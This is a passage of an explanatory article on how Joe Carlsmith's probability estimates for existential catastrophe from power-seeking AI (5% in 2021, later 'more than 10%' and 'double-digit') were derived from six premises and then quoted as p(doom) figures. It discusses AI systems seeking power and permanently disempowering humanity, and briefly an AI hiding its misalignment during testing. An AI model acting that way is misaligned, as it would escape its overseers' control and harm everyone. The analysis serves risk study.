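# How the 5% and "more than 10%" estimates from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI were quoted as p(doom) figures

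## The 2021 report, its six premises and the term p(doom)

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence leads to a disastrous outcome. People usually quote it as a bare percentage next to a name. One such figure comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in April 2021 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) reaches the 5% at the end of an argument of some 27,000 words, by multiplying six probabilities.

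### Carlsmith and Open Philanthropy

Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. Its staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists philosophy degrees from Yale (bachelor's) and Oxford (doctorate). When he joined full-time at the start of 2019, Open Philanthropy was setting up a "worldview investigations" team, which he later led. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith recalled that the team's job was to examine and write down the beliefs that drove Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Colleagues wrote about when very powerful AI might arrive and how it might affect economic growth, while the report on power-seeking fell under "AI bad".

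The team wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the funder's staff or advisers could follow it and either be persuaded or point to the mistake. Its model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes detailed write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of things like anti-malarial bednets. A reader can check one part of such a write-up without redoing the whole. Carlsmith adds that the team knew most of its potential audience would not read this way, but thought it healthy that they could. A worldview investigation was also supposed to end with a tentative quantitative answer to a big question, which later work was expected to revise.

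The number was Carlsmith's own. The report's acknowledgements end with the sentence "The views expressed here are my own." In an October 2024 list of staff writings on AI that includes Carlsmith's work, Open Philanthropy said it had no institutional view on AI that such writings could represent, since its staff often disagree. However, a critic recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy staff had described the report in person as representative of the funder's outlook. Carlsmith has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

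### The vocabulary of the argument

Carlsmith's percentages are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in statements, expressed as probabilities. They do not measure how often something has happened. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of someone whose figure is 20%. That person does not mean that doom has occurred in a fifth of some set of past cases, since no such set exists. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences.

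All but the first of the six are also conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing if another is true. A picnic may have a 10% chance of getting wet, for example, but a nearly 100% chance if it rains. Carlsmith's credence in each premise assumes that all the earlier premises hold. His 40% for the fifth premise, that humanity loses power for good, is therefore his credence in that outcome if the first four premises hold, rather than his overall probability for it.

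Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" as the philosopher Toby Ord does in *The Precipice*, to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any other event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. People could go on living for a very long time after such a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not set exact boundaries for the concept and tells readers to substitute their own definition if they prefer one.

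The argument concerns APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. "Planning" means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. "Strategically aware" means that this model represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would do for it.

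That last property matters because of the report's central hypothesis, that power is useful for almost any objective. If so, an agent that plans well and understands its situation would have a reason to acquire power even if nobody built it to want power. Misaligned power-seeking means that AI systems gain or keep power in ways their makers did not intend, because of problems with the systems' objectives. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

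### The six premises

Each premise includes the words "by 2070". The table lists shortened versions of the premises with Carlsmith's credences, and the last column shows the running product of the credences.

| | Premise | Credence, assuming the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
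| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
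| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, or 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to "~5%". As the right-hand column shows, his credences also imply about a one in seven chance that the first four premises all hold and misaligned AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, though the world recovers in most of those cases.

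Carlsmith gives the least argument for his 65% estimate on the first premise. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy investigations and on expert opinion. He did not discuss that forecast in the report, and he told readers with different forecasts to use their own numbers.

He gave 80% to the second premise because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Training methods might also produce these properties even if nobody asks for them. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables, and the most efficient tables to build are flammable, then there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Most of the remaining 20% reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised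 systems could do the work just as well.

The third premise is the hardest to read because it compares two difficulties. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances, particularly with machine learning, where developers select systems for measurable behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But the premise only concerns whether a system behaves acceptably on the inputs it would actually meet in use. Carlsmith thought this might not be so hard to achieve, because training could select strongly against visible power-seeking and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release. He thought it possible that a system would hide its misalignment by pretending to be better behaved than it is, but considered this a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for.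 However, very profitable capabilities and competition could lead developers to release systems they have doubts about. Weighing these considerations, he gave the premise a probability of 40%.

Carlsmith put the fourth premise at 65%, the probability that some of these tempting but misaligned systems would do serious harm if they were what developers could most easily build. He expected less responsible developers to start using them and others to feel pressure to follow. He didn't go higher chiefly because he expected a good number of warning shots, smaller failures that come early enough for people to react. The trillion-dollar threshold, in 2021 dollars, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated as the cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

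Carlsmith gave the fifth premise 40% because AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without ending human control. An AI system that seeks power may fail to get it. It might lack computing resources or money, it might face defences that other AI systems have strengthened, and governments might respond to a frightening incident with measures that had seemed out of the question. But he thought that a world that had allowed so much damage would be in dire shape, and he did not count on it to recover.

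Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95%, though he said that he had not thought about it very much. He considered the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity very likely to destroy most of the future's potential value. He left the other 5% for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create something good. The word "unintended" matters because Carlsmith allowed that sharing power with AI systems might one day be the right course, if people chose it knowingly.

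### How Carlsmith qualified the figure

Most of the qualifications are in the report's eighth chapter, in the footnotes and in the text around the multiplication of the six premises' probabilities. Some of them change what the 5% refers to.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers the period up to 2070. He chose that year so that he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether his claims were right, but the argument works for any date. A later time horizon (the date by which the event must happen) would raise the probability. Assuming that sufficiently advanced systems get built would also raise it, to about 7.9%, which is the product of the other five premises' probabilities without the first premise's 65%.

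The 5% estimate covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power and those in which misaligned systems do irreparable harm without seeking power. An estimate of the total existential risk from AI would have to include both.

Even for misaligned power-seeking, the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this type could happen with one of the premises false. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith wrote that he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, but called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". That puts his overall estimate for 2070 at roughly 6% or 7%. The abstract gives only the product, about 5%, and does not mention the addition.

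Carlsmith reported in a footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low-end and then high-end values for the premises, the product ran from about 0.1% to about 40%. This wider range shows what the result would be if his best guesses were too pessimistic, or too optimistic, for every premise. Carlsmith took this instability as one more reason not to rely on the numbers, and remarked that the upper end might be the more worrying one.

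Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, so two people who argue over a premise may not have the same event in mind. He considered the overall probability of disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than its parts. He called the scenario "a very specific way things could go" and had a general sense that such visions of the future tend to be wrong. He also mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it. He said he had tried "hazily" to allow for these last two concerns in his credences.

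Carlsmith acknowledged that multiplying many premises can bias the result. As a partial check, he added an appendix that compresses the argument into three premises. He assigned probabilities of 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being difficult and 20% to a catastrophe following from the two. The product is 4.6%, close to the 5% he had reached with six premises. He gave this agreement little weight because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six.

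Carlsmith gave numbers, even though in his words they "should be held very lightly", because he thought the alternative was worse. A phrase such as "significant risk" can cover almost any probability, so two people can both accept it while their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Numbers communicate a best guess, and giving one for each premise lets people find where they disagree. A reader who shares all his credences except the third, and puts that at 80%, arrives at roughly 10% and can see that the third premise accounts for the difference. From the totals alone, the reader could see that they disagreed but not why. Carlsmith wrote that his main point was the existence of "a disturbingly substantive risk" of permanent disempowerment within the lifetimes of people now alive or their children, not the specific numbers.

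### The term p(doom)

The term p(doom) is older than the report. It seems to have first appeared in May 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI. For years it remained jargon there and among some AI researchers. It reached a wide public only in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about where the technology was heading.

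The term p(doom) never had an agreed meaning. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King argued that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should drop the term. He listed several things a speaker might mean by it, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after human-level AI or superintelligence arrives, if it does. These probabilities can be very different. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, and that other people use the term for nuclear war or climate change. He advised naming the exact class of events, at least when talking to someone who understands probability.

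The term p(doom) defines the outcome as loosely as the date. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* criticizes people for lumping together human extinction and human disempowerment, although the two may call for different countermeasures and deserve different starting probabilities. A commenter there suspected that people first conflated them because of how the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed existential catastrophe. The commenter also pointed out that "the probability that we're doomed" can sound like the probability that disaster is already inevitable, when speakers usually mean only the probability that it will happen.

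Carlsmith's 5% matches none of the four meanings that King spelled out. It covers roughly the fifty years after publication and does not assume that anyone builds advanced AI. It also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Critics of the term p(doom) object to this kind of breadth, but the scope of Carlsmith's estimate is explicitly defined, and readers can look the definition up.

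The report does not call its 5% estimate a p(doom), and the term appears in neither its abstract nor its chapter on probabilities. Carlsmith did know the term. In the online discussion of the draft, he remarked that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which puts no probabilities on its premises, leaves its "implied p(doom)" ambiguous. But in 2021 the term was still insiders' language, and the public habit of asking people for their p(doom) began about two years later.

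## The author's later figures: "more than 10%" in 2022 and "double-digit" in 2025

In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He put the note in the abstract, in the introduction and at the start of the eighth chapter, which contains the probabilities. He gave no reason for the change and no new credences for the six premises. He left the rest of the chapter unchanged, so it opens with the new estimate but still gives the six credences from 2021 and their product, about 5%.

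He seems to have added the note while preparing the report for a preprint server, where it appeared in June 2022. That version's bibliography lists 29 April as the access date for its web links.

The note in the eighth chapter differs a little from the one in the abstract. In the chapter, Carlsmith wrote that his "probability estimates" had shifted. The plural suggests that some of his estimates for the six premises had moved along with the total. He also called the new figure his "overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The 5% covered only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, and he had said he would add a percentage point or two for the others. If "overall" includes those other cases, the 2021 figure to compare with the new one is 6% or 7%. The abstract, however, gives the new figure directly after the 5%, as an update of the same estimate.

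"More than 10%" is also a floor, compatible with both 11% and 40%. In 2021 Carlsmith had given a central estimate and described how far it moved, but the note does neither. A floor is enough to argue that a risk deserves serious attention. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the same form in 2016, when he put the chance of AI transforming the world within twenty years at "at least 10%". But readers don't learn the actual estimate from a floor, and they may well remember the floor instead. Listing Carlsmith's figure in a table as 10% is an error, because "more than 10%" excludes 10% itself.

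### What could produce more than 10%

The product of the six credences has to rise by a factor of about 1.95 to get from 5.1% to 10%. The table shows some changes to the 2021 credences and the probability that results from each.

| Change to the 2021 credences | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 (APS systems are feasible) from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 (strong incentives to build them) both to 100% | 9.9% |
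| Premise 3 (safe systems are much harder to build) from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 5 (humanity permanently loses power) from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 1 to 90% and premise 3 to 60% | 10.7% |
| Each of the first five premises up by a seventh, to about 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% | 10.0% |

On the 2021 numbers, expecting advanced AI sooner would not by itself have raised Carlsmith's estimate above 10%. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would reach only 7.9%, and the extra point or two he allowed for other kinds of catastrophe would bring it to between 8.9% and 9.9%. The total could pass 10% only if that allowance grew as well, because those catastrophes also need advanced AI to exist. Scaling the allowance up in the same proportion as the rest would give a total between about 9.4% and 11%.

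Premises 3 and 5 are the only ones that could raise the total above 10% on their own, and either would have to go to about 78%. The other four start too high to double. But as the last row of the table shows, raising each of five credences by a seventh has the same effect, and most people would struggle to notice a shift of that size in their own opinions. A reader therefore cannot tell from the note alone whether Carlsmith changed his mind a great deal about one premise or slightly about five.

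These calculations change some credences and hold the others fixed, which may be unrealistic. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for the third premise, he mentioned that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems arrive earlier, there is less time for that work. He also argued that when capabilities advance very quickly, people have less time to learn from early failures and correct them, which bears on the fourth and fifth premises. Someone who came to expect faster AI progress might therefore raise several credences at once. Faster AI progress could then explain the whole increase, even though a higher credence in the first premise could not explain it alone.

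Whatever Carlsmith thought about timing, a total above 10% means he must have become more worried about what happens once APS systems can be built, leaving aside the small allowance for other scenarios. His 2021 credences imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible. For the total to exceed 10%, that conditional probability would have to exceed 15% if the first premise stayed at 65%, or 11% if it rose to 90%. Even with the first premise at 100%, the conditional probability would have to exceed 10%.

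### Carlsmith's explanation in 2023

Carlsmith confirmed this a year after the note, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The essay is about people who get more worried each time they see a new AI system, even though they had expected the systems to improve. He used his own 5% as an example of the mistake. He wrote that he realised "fairly quickly" after releasing the report that the number was too low, and he connects this to the edit in a footnote.

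Carlsmith had put 65% on the systems being developed, so his 5% implied that if they did arrive, he would feel about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he did not expect to feel that sure when faced with a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, let alone billions of such machines. He expected to be "More than 8% scared." Because this reasoning assumes that the systems have been developed, the correction applies to premises 2 to 6 taken together, and he did not divide it among them.

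Carlsmith blamed the error on how weakly people feel about distant things, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart", and puts the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability of doom should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. But if they can't quite feel the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, they might say 20% instead of 50%, which lowers the total to 18%. If GPT-6 then turns out to be as smart as they expected and frightens them into saying 50% after all, they have learned little beyond what they had already predicted, so the 18% was too low by their own standards. Carlsmith credited Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the report, with pointing out some of these dynamics to him years earlier.

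Carlsmith acknowledged that future fear might be a poor guide. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but they should not raise their estimate in advance to match. He called the decision whether to trust future fear a judgement call. He tends to side with his future self, who will have seen more, and he accepted that finding advanced AI less frightening than he expected should count too. His argument will persuade readers who think that their reaction to a powerful AI system would reflect something real about it. For readers who think their reaction would be more like the phobia, the essay explains why Carlsmith's number changed but doesn't give them much reason to change their own.

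The essay also checks how surprising the change was. A person with consistent credences should expect their future credence, on average, to equal their present one. If a credence *c* has a probability *p* of rising to *x* times *c*, those cases alone contribute *p* × *x* × *c* to the average. The average has to equal *c*, so *p* can be at most 1/*x*. In 2021, then, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would ever more than double his estimate, and he did so soon afterwards. He asked whether he had really received evidence worrying enough to justify that, answered "Maybe," and offered the alternative that he had simply been wrong.

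Even so, some increase was likely. Carlsmith used an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat travels down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten would kill the people on board, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. Carlsmith's 2021 credences have the same structure. He gave a 65% chance to APS systems being feasible, and learning that they were would raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. This explains an increase of that size, but not a figure above 10%.

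By Carlsmith's own account, much of the increase from 5% in 2021 to more than 10% in 2022 was probably a correction to an estimate that had been too low when he published it. A reader comparing the two numbers could easily but mistakenly conclude that events of that year had doubled the danger. The increase is also smaller when measured from the 6% or 7% that includes his extra allowance, since a total of just over 10% would then be a rise of about half.

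His estimate was also never very steady. In 2021 his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so the 10% he set as a minimum in 2022 was the top of his earlier range. In 2023 he still described days when he could not see how things would go well, and others when the whole story sounded "pretty specific". Grace suggested to him that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time, and that this part changes from day to day.

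In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had "put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%", though he had not called the figure a p(doom) in the report. He also used "p(doom)" for the total in the GPT-6 example. At the start of the essay he defined AI doom as existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is close to what the report measured. So when other people described the 5% as Carlsmith's p(doom), they were restating it in terms he had used himself. A reader who sees only the sentence about 2070 learns the date but has to guess what doom means.

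### The shorter version of the report

In March 2023, two months before the essay, Carlsmith announced an edited version of the report, less than half as long as the original. He wrote it for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection of academic papers that Oxford University Press published in September 2025. In the announcement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he quoted from the conclusion, which has the same figure as the May 2022 note, "greater than 10%", but for a slightly different event.

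The estimate is now the probability that Carlsmith himself will live to see humanity "permanently and involuntarily disempowered" by AI systems that people have lost control over. This is the fifth premise of the 2021 argument, without the further step that disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Omitting that step hardly affects the number, since the 2021 credences give 5.4% without it and 5.1% with it. The deadline has also changed from 2070 to the end of Carlsmith's life, which has no fixed date. The two are probably not far apart, because he originally chose 2070 as a date that he and many readers might live to see.

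The surrounding sentences restate the 2021 premises in the same order, with words in place of probabilities. Carlsmith thought it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become feasible in his lifetime, and he expected strong incentives to build them. He found it "quite plausible" that keeping them from seeking power would be difficult, and "plausible" both that people would deploy them anyway and that efforts to contain the damage would fail. These phrases could fit the 2021 credences or considerably higher ones. He now called the risk "disturbingly high", having called it "disturbingly substantive" in 2021.

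Riley Harris wrote a *Summary* of the shorter version and asked Carlsmith for feedback on it. The *Summary* went back to the fixed date and kept the idea that several things have to go wrong together, reporting a greater than 10% chance that three events would all occur by 2070. In a footnote, Harris described the essay as a rough quantitative model that could be useful even to readers who would choose very different probabilities.

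### The November 2025 statement

Carlsmith gave his next figure in his post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He wrote that he saw a "significant (read: double-digit)" chance that the technology being developed by Anthropic and similar companies would end up "destroying the entire future of the human species". He had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

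The table sets this beside the earlier statements.

| | Figure | Event | Deadline | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021, report | About 5% | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Misaligned power-seeking, with all six premises true |
| May 2022, note | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Power-seeking AI |
| March 2023, shorter version | Greater than 10% | Permanent, involuntary disempowerment | Carlsmith's lifetime | AI systems that people have lost control over |
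| November 2025, career post | "Double-digit" | Destruction of humanity's "entire future" | None | Technology built by companies like Anthropic |

Carlsmith probably used the 2025 phrase to mean existential catastrophe in the wider sense, though it sounds like extinction. The phrase is nearly the same as one from his March 2022 talk to a Harvard student group, where he described an existential risk as one that threatens to "destroy the entire future", along with everything humanity might go on to achieve. Shortly after the 2025 phrase, he again included outcomes other than extinction when he wrote that Anthropic itself had a "serious chance" of contributing to humanity's "extinction or full-scale disempowerment". He gave no number for that chance.

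Read literally, the 2025 sentence covers more causes than the 2021 figure, which left out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. Elsewhere in the post, Carlsmith named AI-powered authoritarianism as another threat he cares about. But most of the surrounding discussion is about misalignment, so he may have had only that in mind. The sentence also has no deadline, and it is unclear whether he was assuming that the companies will succeed in building what they are trying to build. That assumption would raise the figure.

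These differences can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, because a catastrophe from any cause at any date is at least as likely as one from power-seeking AI by 2070. If Carlsmith still held his May 2022 view and meant the same kind of catastrophe, that view already implied a double-digit figure for the broader claim. The 2025 statement is therefore not evidence that his estimate had risen. He did say in the post that he had become more pessimistic as a result of spending much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could see for making superintelligence safe, but he didn't put a number on the change.

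"Double-digit" is also very imprecise, since it covers everything from 10% to 99%. In 2021 Carlsmith had preferred numbers to purely qualitative terms such as "significant risk", but in 2025 he wrote "significant" himself and explained it as "double-digit". That excludes an estimate of 2%, but it fits both the view that catastrophe is unlikely and the view that it is nearly certain.

Carlsmith appears not to have published a newer figure in 2026.

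### How readers reworded the statement

The first rewording appeared within eighteen hours, in an automated summary by SummaryBot on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carlsmith had posted the piece. The summary gave his estimate as a "nontrivial (double-digit) chance that frontier AI could destroy or disempower humanity". "Nontrivial" is weaker than Carlsmith's "significant". SummaryBot also seems to have merged the sentence containing the number with the later one about extinction or disempowerment, so "double-digit" now explicitly covers disempowerment. This happens to bring the event closer to the 2021 definition than Carlsmith's own sentence did. However, "chance that frontier AI could" hedges twice, and taken literally it concerns whether AI would be able to destroy humanity, not whether it will.

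A day later the commenter David Reinstein pasted in part of a critique from another automated tool, which had graded the post B-. The critique credited Carlsmith with "explicitly acknowledging double-digit extinction probabilities", but Carlsmith had given no figure for extinction alone. His double-digit figure was for existential catastrophe, which also includes futures in which people survive without power. Someone with a 15% credence in existential catastrophe could therefore have a single-digit probability of extinction.

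Greg Colbourn, a commenter who thought the post read as a case against taking the job, quoted more than a dozen passages to support this. They include the "serious chance" sentence but not the one with "double-digit", so he seems to have found other passages more damning than the number. During the first week, commenters on the forum asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build advanced AI and whether its investors could replace its chief executive. None of them asked Carlsmith what period his probability covered or how he had reached it.

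In a separate discussion of the post, another commenter argued for holding people to a higher standard when they work for a company whose product has "double-digit-odds of destroying the world". The commenter stated the odds as a property of the product, like a failure rate, rather than as one person's credence. They may well have shared Carlsmith's view and been speaking for themselves, but a reader who saw only this phrase couldn't tell that the figure began as someone's estimate.

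### A total without its parts

People who quote Carlsmith's 5% without the six premises leave out the part of the report that he considered most useful for finding disagreements. Carlsmith himself gave a total three times after April 2021, in the note, in the conclusion of the shorter version and in the career post, without putting a new number on any premise.

Carlsmith had good reason to give only a "double-digit" figure in his 2025 career post, where a six-step calculation would have been out of place. He mentioned the risk so that nobody would take his joining Anthropic as a sign that he thought its work was safe, and he pointed to his other writing on the subject. He then argued that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that argument is about as strong at 12% as at 50%.

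The answer doesn't work for the May 2022 note, which Carlsmith placed in the report itself, directly above the calculation it superseded. Six new numbers would have taken up one line there. He may have thought them not worth the trouble. He had always treated the figures as rough, and a new set could have suggested a precision he didn't claim.

The 2023 essay suggests a likelier reason, which is that he reached the new figure by a different method. In 2021 he calculated the total by multiplying the probabilities of his premises. He later considered what that total implied about a world with APS systems, didn't believe it, and raised the total. He could do this without deciding which premise's probability had been too low. He had also warned in 2021 that multiplying many probabilities can make the result too low, partly because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability,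 so he had some grounds for trusting a direct judgement over the product.

Even so, once Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises no longer matched his total, readers could not tell exactly where they disagreed with him. Suppose a reader in 2021 agreed with him on everything except the third premise, put that at 80%, and so arrived at about 10%. That reader knew which premise explained the difference. After May 2022 his total may have been close to theirs, but they could not tell whether he had adopted their view of that premise or still disagreed about it and had become more pessimistic about something else.

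## How the first readers and reviewers used the 5%

Carlsmith's first readers had the report's six premises to work from, and many responded with their own numbers. He posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2021 as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and asked for feedback. Over the next two years or so, commenters, a newsletter and reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy worked through the argument. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

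### The 5% restated as 95%

Rob Bensinger replied two days after the post went up. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He wrote that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means being about 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Adding Carlsmith's extra point or two for other scenarios barely changed that. Bensinger thought the world already looked like one where the catastrophe happens unless something surprising prevents it. He asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate above 6% or so if the present evidence could not, and he suspected a mistake in the method.

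The restatement is correct arithmetic, but "95% confident" can sound like confidence that people will handle the technology well, and only part of it is. Carlsmith's credences divide the 95 points roughly like this:

| How the catastrophe fails to happen by 2070 | Points |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35 |
| They are feasible, but there are no strong incentives to build them | 13 |
| Safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones | 31 |
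| Misaligned systems do less than $1 trillion of damage | 7 |
| They do more, but humanity keeps or regains power | 8 |

About half of the 95 percentage points therefore come from the chance that at least one of the first two premises is false, in which case nobody has to control a dangerous system. A reader who has only the 5% total can calculate the 95% but can't tell how much of it comes from each premise.

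On 1 May, Carlsmith replied in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he was open to 5% being too low or too high. He took the charge of overconfidence seriously, but he saw nothing odd in being 95% sure that one particular thing won't kill or disempower everybody. He thought the right level of confidence depended on the evidence about that thing. He would raise his estimate if, for example, a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with equally good models, agreed on a higher number. He also described a man called Bob who had been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob were about to be right this time, the world would look the same as it does now, and people should still doubt him.

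Another commenter backed Carlsmith on this point. Bensinger thought that a 5% estimate was just as extreme as a 95% one, but the commenter argued that the two outcomes don't start out equally likely, because most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen. That is right for specific scenarios picked at random, but people take this one seriously because of an argument for it, as the commenter granted. How likely it is then depends on how good the argument is, which brings the question back to the premises.

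On LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo restated part of the calculation in the same way. He multiplied the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises, 40% × 65% × 40%, and got about 10%. As he read it, Carlsmith was 90% sure that people would solve the alignment problem in time even if APS systems were possible and everyone wanted them. Kokotajlo couldn't be that sure, because he thought the world dealt so badly with simpler problems. Carlsmith replied that 10% was not obviously overconfident. Two years later, Carlsmith made much the same criticism of his own figure.

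The forum thread also contains an early example of someone quoting the estimate without its conditions. One commenter summed up the dispute by placing Carlsmith, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a 2008 survey and Karnofsky's 2016 post "all at about a 3% estimate of AI risk", compared with about 30% for AI safety researchers. Carlsmith's figure was at least 5%, by 2070. The 80,000 Hours estimate was a range of 1% to 10% over a century, and it included severe but non-existential catastrophes. Karnofsky's figure was about AI transforming the world, not about catastrophe.

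### Shah's 4% and Soares's 77%

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the report in the *Alignment Newsletter* in December 2021. He gave the 5% with its date and cause, said that it came from multiplying the probabilities of six claims, and explained that it was a lower bound. Shah had also estimated these probabilities himself before looking at Carlsmith's, and his came to 3%. He then decided that his probability for the fourth claim, that deployed systems do serious damage, was too low, and correcting it brought his estimate to about 4%. He attributed the remaining gap to his greater optimism about possible remedies and called the gap tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

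The same issue covered a much more pessimistic response. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. He used the three-premise version from the report's appendix and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%, which he thought was still a bit low. He attributed most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that advanced AI would take longer than he expected.

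To support the 85% on timing, Soares pointed to how much AI had changed since 1970. He added that computers could now do things sceptics had once said they could not, such as recognise images and play Go, and that people now struggled to name the next barrier.

His 95% on alignment required only that the problem be too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, not that it be harder than any problem engineers had faced before. He expected that period to be chaotic, with developers retraining a system until it stopped showing signs of hostile plans and then deploying it. Carlsmith thought a lab head who saw an AI system planning to kill everyone would react much more strongly.

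The last 95% reflects doubts about warning shots. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He expected the world to waste any such warning, as he thought it was wasting the lesson of Covid-19. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling but cited the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as a counterexample. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters.

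Carlsmith partly conceded the point about the narrowness of that range of capabilities. He wrote that he had been thinking about revising his credence in the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more correlated than he had allowed. This is the closest thing to a clue about which premise he revised his credence in before the May 2022 note. A large increase in that credence could have raised the total above 10% by itself, but he never said he had made one.

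Carlsmith also explained how his estimate could differ so much from Soares's without one large disagreement. He gave more weight to hopeful possibilities on many questions, including timing, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments. Where Soares was above 90% on a premise, Carlsmith often saw a real chance that it was false, and these differences compounded over several premises.

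### The commissioned reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, to give a probability for each premise. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it told them that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith published ten of the responses in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and later added Eli Lifland's and Ben Levinstein's. An economist also wrote a review but did not want it made public.

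The table lists each reviewer's credences by premise number, with the reviewers ordered from the highest total to the lowest. For Soares, it uses the six figures he chose quickly in his comments.

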